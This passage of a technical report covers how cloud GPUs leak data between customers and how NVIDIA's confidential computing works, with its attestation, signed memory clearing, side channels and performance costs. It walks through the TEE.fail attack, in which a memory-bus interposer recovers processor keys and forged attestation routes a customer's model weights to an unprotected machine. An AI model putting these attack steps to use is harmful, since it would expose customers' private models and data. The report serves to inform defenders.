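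A cloud customer can run a similar test but learns much less from a clean result. Suppose a provider has 1,000 free GPUs and assigns them at random. A customer who rents a GPU, leaves a marker in its memory, ends the rental and immediately rents another has a 0.1 percent chance of getting the same card. On any other card, the customer would find no marker even if the provider cleared nothing. The customer can check whether the card is the same by comparing the GPUs' unique IDs, as long as the virtual machine shows the physical card's ID.

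The customer also can't see all of the memory. When Maurice and colleagues tried to read the whole card from inside a virtual machine, the hypervisor blocked them and they got only meaningless values. An operator with access to the host can examine much more.

A test that finds no leftover data in global memory does not rule out leaks from local memory, where LeftoverLocals found its data. Sorensen and Khlaaf published test programs for local memory that cover several programming interfaces. But in 2024 they knew of no common standard for how GPUs should protect sensitive data, and no portable set of tests for simple memory leaks.

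### How exposed the large clouds are

Sorensen and Khlaaf thought many cloud GPUs were probably safe from LeftoverLocals because providers such as AWS and Azure were unlikely to share a GPU between customers. They added that they had no conclusive evidence, since little was public about how these systems worked.

Sorensen and Khlaaf's reasoning still holds for the GPUs that run most large models. AWS, Google and Lambda all document whole-GPU rentals, and when one customer has the whole card, no other customer can read its local memory between kernels. However, the three largest clouds now also rent out fractions of a GPU. Sorensen and Khlaaf expected virtualization to divide the GPU physically, which would protect local memory. But in some arrangements, virtual machines take turns on the same multiprocessors, so their protection depends on whether the driver or hardware clears local memory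 at each switch.

Renting out whole GPUs also does nothing to protect data left on them from the next customer, as Maurice and colleagues showed with virtual machines that each had a GPU to themselves. The argument that large clouds seldom share GPUs therefore applies only to leaks between customers using the same GPU at the same time.

Providers have published more since 2024, but little of it concerns how they clear GPUs. AWS has announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a hypervisor component that controls all access to virtual machines' memory, processor registers and devices. AWS checked it using *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that software behaves as specified. This is strong evidence that one virtual machine can't reach a GPU assigned to another. It would show that a GPU's memory was empty when the hypervisor assigned it only if the specification included that requirement.

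Large providers probably do clear GPU memory, because the risk has been public since at least 2013 and clearing takes almost no resources, but outsiders have to take this on trust. A provider could offer better evidence by describing its handover process and letting an independent auditor run a canary test that checks the same card before and after a handover and includes on-chip memory. None of the provider statements cited above reports such a test.

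Customers can overwrite the GPU's memory before ending a rental. This may miss some pieces, but it removes most of the data at almost no cost. It only works if they have time before the machine stops. Google Cloud stops every machine with a GPU for server maintenance. Customers with standard machines get an hour's notice, but Google advises anyone who wants a warning not to use its cheaper *spot* machines.

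## Encrypted GPU memory and confidential computing

*Confidential computing* is a hardware mode designed to prevent even the server's operator from accessing a customer's data. It is the strictest isolation that NVIDIA sells for GPUs. NVIDIA introduced it with the H100, and it requires a CPU that can protect a whole virtual machine, using technology such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP.

In confidential computing mode, the H100 encrypts data moving between the CPU and the GPU, but it stores the data unencrypted in global memory and relies on access controls to keep others out. People sometimes call this encrypted GPU memory, which is misleading.

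NVIDIA publishes few details about how confidential computing works on its GPUs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) pieces the design together from patents, the open parts of NVIDIA's driver and experiments on H100s.

### From a protected virtual machine to a trusted GPU

The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor doesn't have. The operator then connects a GPU directly to that machine. Before the customer sends any data to the GPU, software in the virtual machine checks that the GPU is genuine and runs the expected firmware. This check is called *attestation*:

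1. The software obtains a chain of certificates for the GPU. The chain starts with a key that NVIDIA built into the chip and ends with NVIDIA's own root certificate. The software uses its own copy of the root certificate, so a manipulated driver can't supply a false one.
2. It asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
3. The GPU sends a signed report with 64 measurements, which include fingerprints of its firmware and settings.
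4. The software compares these with reference values that NVIDIA has signed for that version of the firmware and driver.
5. If everything matches, the customer can allow the GPU to start work.

Attestation would detect altered firmware that an operator had installed on the card, but not flaws in NVIDIA's genuine firmware, most of which outsiders can't inspect.

The driver and the GPU establish a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys on an H100. Each kind of traffic has its own keys, usually one for each direction. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's encrypted memory, so the two exchange data through a *staging buffer* in ordinary host memory. The driver encrypts a prompt and puts it in the buffer. The GPU fetches it over PCIe and decrypts it into a protected region that covers most of its global memory. Replies take the same route back. If the operator changes or resends a message,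 the receiver's check fails.

A *firewall* on the GPU blocks other ways into the protected region. Normally, the host can read and change a GPU's memory and control registers through address windows on the PCIe connection. Gu, Valdez and colleagues read every 4-byte field in the 16-megabyte window for control registers. In ordinary mode, 7.94 percent of the fields returned a nonzero value, compared with 0.02 percent (1,042 fields) in confidential mode. The operator needs some of these 1,042 fields to manage the card, but NVIDIA has not documented them all, so outsiders can't tell whether any reveal something sensitive.

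### Clearing by a security processor

In ordinary mode, NVIDIA's driver clears GPU memory by sending commands to a *copy engine*, a circuit that moves data to and from global memory. Those commands pass through host memory, where a malicious operator could alter them. In confidential mode, the driver sends them to SEC2, a small security processor on the GPU that accepts signed commands:

1. When the driver frees memory pages, it prepares commands to overwrite them.
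2. It signs the commands with a key shared only with the GPU.
3. SEC2 checks the signature and overwrites the pages. If someone has changed the commands, the check fails.

Older drivers used the same key for clearing and for other signed commands. Newer ones use a separate key for clearing, which limits the damage if one key leaks.

The commands are signed but not encrypted, so the operator can read them. SEC2 also can't encrypt anything it sends back, so its "finished" signal is unprotected. An operator might be able to forge that signal and make the driver reuse memory that still holds old data. The danger seems small because the whole GPU belongs to one virtual machine at that point, and the next program to receive the memory would normally belong to the same customer.

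Clearing matters more when the GPU passes to another customer. NVIDIA's patents describe a reset in which SEC2 ensures that the GPU deletes its keys and wipes its memory before the host can access that memory again. This design is stronger than ordinary clearing between customers, which depends on the provider's procedure. Gu, Valdez and colleagues traced the clearing commands but do not report searching the memory for leftover data afterwards, so a canary test would still be useful.

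### What each GPU generation encrypts

NVIDIA's A100 and older GPUs came before this feature. The two generations that have it differ mainly in how they protect NVLink:

| Where the data is | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B100, B200) |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory of the protected virtual machine | Encrypted by the processor | Encrypted by the processor |
| PCIe between processor and GPU | Contents encrypted | Contents encrypted |
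| NVLink between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
| Global memory on the GPU | Access-controlled only | Access-controlled, probably not encrypted |

Sources disagree about two of these entries. Jain and colleagues write that both generations encrypt NVLink. But Gu, Valdez and colleagues cite an NVIDIA presentation according to which Hopper leaves it unencrypted for performance, even in the mode that lets one virtual machine use several GPUs. The presentation is the better evidence. An operator who could tap the links between H100s might therefore read the activations passing between them.

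Sources also disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts its global memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists this encryption as one of Blackwell's improvements. Jain and colleagues describe the memory as unencrypted in both generations, because encryption would slow every read of the weights. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write loosely of data being encrypted in GPU memory, but their list of encrypted paths includes only PCIe transfers, commands to the GPU and NVLink. None of the three tested the memory itself, so it is safer for customers to assume that it is unencrypted until NVIDIA documents otherwise.

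### Which leaks this prevents

| Route | Protection |
|---|---|
| Data left in global memory | Covered by signed clearing and a reset |
| Operator reads or changes data through the host's software | Covered |
| Someone records PCIe traffic | Contents covered, sizes and times partly exposed |
| Timing between tenants on one GPU | Covered only if one customer has the whole GPU |
| Timing between users of one model service | Not covered |
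| Probes on the server's main memory | Out of scope for Intel and AMD, and successfully attacked |
| Probes inside the GPU's package | Out of scope |
| Operator interrupts the service | Out of scope |

Confidential computing closes a serious leak by encrypting PCIe traffic. Jain and colleagues describe an earlier attack, Hermes, that rebuilt complete neural networks from recorded PCIe traffic alone. With confidential computing, the weights in that recording would be encrypted.

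Confidential computing protects against other tenants mostly by giving one virtual machine the whole GPU, which any customer can also get by renting a whole card. Encryption does not change how long a kernel runs or which cache entries it displaces, so if several customers shared a confidential GPU, they might still affect each other's timing.

NVIDIA makes timing harder to measure in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid found that CUDA's event timer sometimes returned negative values and that kernel profiling tools switched off automatically. They describe both as deliberate protections against side channels. But they could still measure time with another clock on the GPU, so an attacker's program probably could too.

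Users of one language-model service remain exposed to each other if they share a prefix cache, because the same serving process handles their prompts inside the same protected virtual machine. It is unclear whether confidential computing would stop Rowhammer attacks.

### What the operator can still observe

Encryption hides what a message contains but not when the driver sends it. Gu, Valdez and colleagues found that the H100's command channel also exposed command headers and a table of the addresses where the commands were stored. The driver encrypted the body of each command but left the headers and the table readable in host memory.

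An operator can find this table because its first entry is its own address. The table starts at the beginning of a 4-kilobyte page, so the operator only has to check whether the first value on each page matches the page's address. In a virtual machine with 64 gigabytes of memory, like the ones in the study, that takes at most about 16.8 million reads, which a computer can do quickly. The operator can then use the table to find the headers. One header field gives the number of pieces in a command, and when there is more than one, this number often identifies the type of command.

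How long a transfer took also revealed something about its size. The researchers timed 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GPU's control processor, and those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes. They recommend encrypting the headers too, and either making every command take the same time or adding random delays.

These leaks reveal what the driver is doing, not the weights or the text of a prompt. The researchers did not try to identify a model from the leaks. They learned least about the path that carries weights and prompts, because NVIDIA's CUDA software is closed-source. They could see that this path used the expected keys, but had to infer much of the rest. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA and do not mention a reply.

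An operator could probably learn more by counting transfers. Serving software typically copies each new token back to the CPU, so if the GPU is handling a single request, the number of copies would give the length of the reply. Testing this on a confidential GPU would show whether an operator can distinguish these copies from other traffic.

The operator can also measure the server's power draw. In one test by Asad and Grunseid, a confidential B200 used 545 watts with 16 simultaneous requests and 712 watts with 64. Power use therefore still reveals how busy the model is, and it might help identify a known model, as it did in Energon's tests on an ordinary GPU.

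### TEE.fail and forged attestation

Confidential computing relies on the processor keeping its keys secret. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) extracted such keys by placing a device between the processor and its DDR5 memory. The device recorded all memory traffic and, according to The Hacker News (2025), cost less than $1,000 to build from standard parts.

The recorded traffic was encrypted deterministically, so the same value written to the same address always produced the same ciphertext. Suppose a program stores either 0 or 1 at some address, and the attacker sees only two encrypted values there, X and Y. If the attacker knows that the value was 0 when X appeared, then Y must mean 1. With enough such matches, the attacker can build a dictionary that translates encrypted values back into the originals. The researchers used this weakness to recover secret keys from both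 Intel's and AMD's systems, including keys that sign attestation reports.

Their attack on NVIDIA's system did not read any GPU memory. Instead, it made an unprotected machine look protected:

1. The attacker uses a stolen processor key to sign a false report, which certifies an ordinary virtual machine as a protected one.
2. The attacker obtains a genuine attestation report from a confidential GPU in a different computer and presents it as their own.
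3. The customer's software checks both reports, finds valid signatures and sends its data.
4. The data arrive on a machine without any protection, where the attacker can read everything.

The researchers demonstrated this with a program for hosting data-analysis notebooks and an interface for a language model. The attack worked because only software, which the attacker now controlled, tied the GPU's report to the machine that presented it. A customer who uploaded private weights after checking the report would give the attacker the complete model. The other attacks on confidential GPUs described here yield much less.

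The attacker needs physical access to a suitable server, as SecurityWeek points out, so another cloud customer could not do this. A large provider can guard its buildings and watch its staff. The risk is greater with a small or unknown host, where the customer may have chosen confidential computing because they had no other reason to trust the operator. The attacker also doesn't have to tamper with the server the customer believes they are using, because they could use a key stolen from one machine to make another appear trustworthy until the manufacturer revoked the key.

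AMD does not plan to fix the problem because its design does not cover physical attacks, according to AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel (2025) also considers such attacks out of scope and lists three generations of its server processors as affected, up to the Xeon 6. Asad and Grunseid ran their tests on a Xeon 6, so buying a new GPU does not avoid the weakness.

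NVIDIA's threat model covers an operator who records or alters PCIe traffic, changes the GPU's firmware or moves the card to another machine. It excludes opening the chip's package to probe the memory, which is difficult and likely to destroy the GPU. The CPU's memory modules are a much easier target for an attacker with physical access.

Attackers can also exploit software flaws. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in both TDX and SEV-SNP, and Gu, Valdez and colleagues warn that an attacker who breaks into the protected virtual machine also gains control of its GPU. Customers therefore depend on the provider to update the firmware of the processor as well as the GPU.

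### The cost in speed

Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same server with confidential computing on and off. The server had eight B200s. They work for a company called Confidential.ai, which presumably has an interest in showing that the technology is practical, but they also published the unfavourable results:

| Workload | GPUs | Cost of confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B on standard serving software | 1 | 34–39% fewer tokens per second |
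| Qwen2.5-72B on modified serving software | 1 | Usually about 1% or less, 6.5% at worst |
| MiniMax-M2.7, replies of 2,048 tokens | 4 | 1.5% fewer tokens per second |
| MiniMax-M2.7, replies of 2,048 tokens | 8 | About 3% fewer tokens per second |
| MiniMax-M2.7, replies of 256 tokens | 8 | 14% fewer tokens per second |
| Training a mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion weights | 8 | 11% more time per step |
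| Training a 41-billion-weight model with 16-bit numbers | 8 | 13% more time per step |
| Training the same model with 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% more time per step |

An operator who loses 3 percent needs about 103 servers to do the work of 100. An operator who loses 35 percent needs 154.

Most of the slowdown from confidential mode on a single GPU comes from communication with the CPU. Each command to start work on the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. With vLLM, a small model needed about 185 commands for each decode step, adding about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5. Software can avoid this delay by recording a series of kernels as a *CUDA graph* and starting them with one command. In a synthetic test, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long without a graph but only 1.04 times as long with one.

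SGLang, the standard software in the table's first row, lost time in another way. It normally copies each new token to the processor while the GPU works on the next one. Confidential mode made the GPU wait for the copy, and Asad and Grunseid fixed this by moving the copying to a separate thread. The table's first two rows exaggerate the effect of the fix, because the second row's model is much larger and a fixed delay is a smaller share of its longer steps. But they also report that the fix cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without confidential computing. This is good evidence that most of the loss was avoidable.

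Encrypting NVLink traffic between GPUs adds overhead that better software can reduce but not remove. Common exchanges between the GPUs lost about 10 percent of their bandwidth, and a small write to another GPU took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. Training slows the most because the GPUs constantly exchange results. Asad and Grunseid summarize the training overhead as 10 to 13 percent, but that range leaves out the 24 percent they measured with 8-bit numbers.

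Jain and colleagues cite earlier estimates of 10 to 20 percent more delay, which fall between the best and worst results in the table. Customers should therefore ask which serving software was tested before relying on a measurement.

Services that keep part of a model in host memory would slow down much more. Encrypted transfers from the processor to a B200 reached between 3.5 and 10 gigabytes per second in different tests, compared with about 52 unencrypted. At those speeds, loading the 16 gigabytes of weights in the L4 example would take between 1.6 and 4.6 seconds instead of 0.3. The delay hardly matters if it happens once at startup, but it would greatly slow generation if the software moved weights for every token.

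Confidential mode also stops GPUs from exchanging data directly with a network card, so a model spread over several servers must send data through the CPUs. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this overhead or the time attestation takes. Newer hardware standards would let the GPU read a protected virtual machine's memory directly and encrypt the PCIe link itself. Linux gained its first support for this in February 2026, but NVIDIA's drivers still relied on staging buffers for both Hopper and Blackwell.

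### Where customers can rent it

In September 2025, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud were the only clouds that offered confidential H100s for regular use, according to *Confidential LLM Inference*. No cloud offered Blackwell's B100 in confidential mode at the time. The Blackwell measurements from 2026 come from a server that Asad and Grunseid controlled themselves, so they don't show that customers can rent the same setup.

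Renting such a machine protects a model only if the customer's software checks the attestation before sending anything secret. The customer can enforce this by storing the weights encrypted and releasing the key only to a machine that passes. The customer also has to decide which firmware versions to accept, and to stop accepting a version once someone finds a serious flaw in it.
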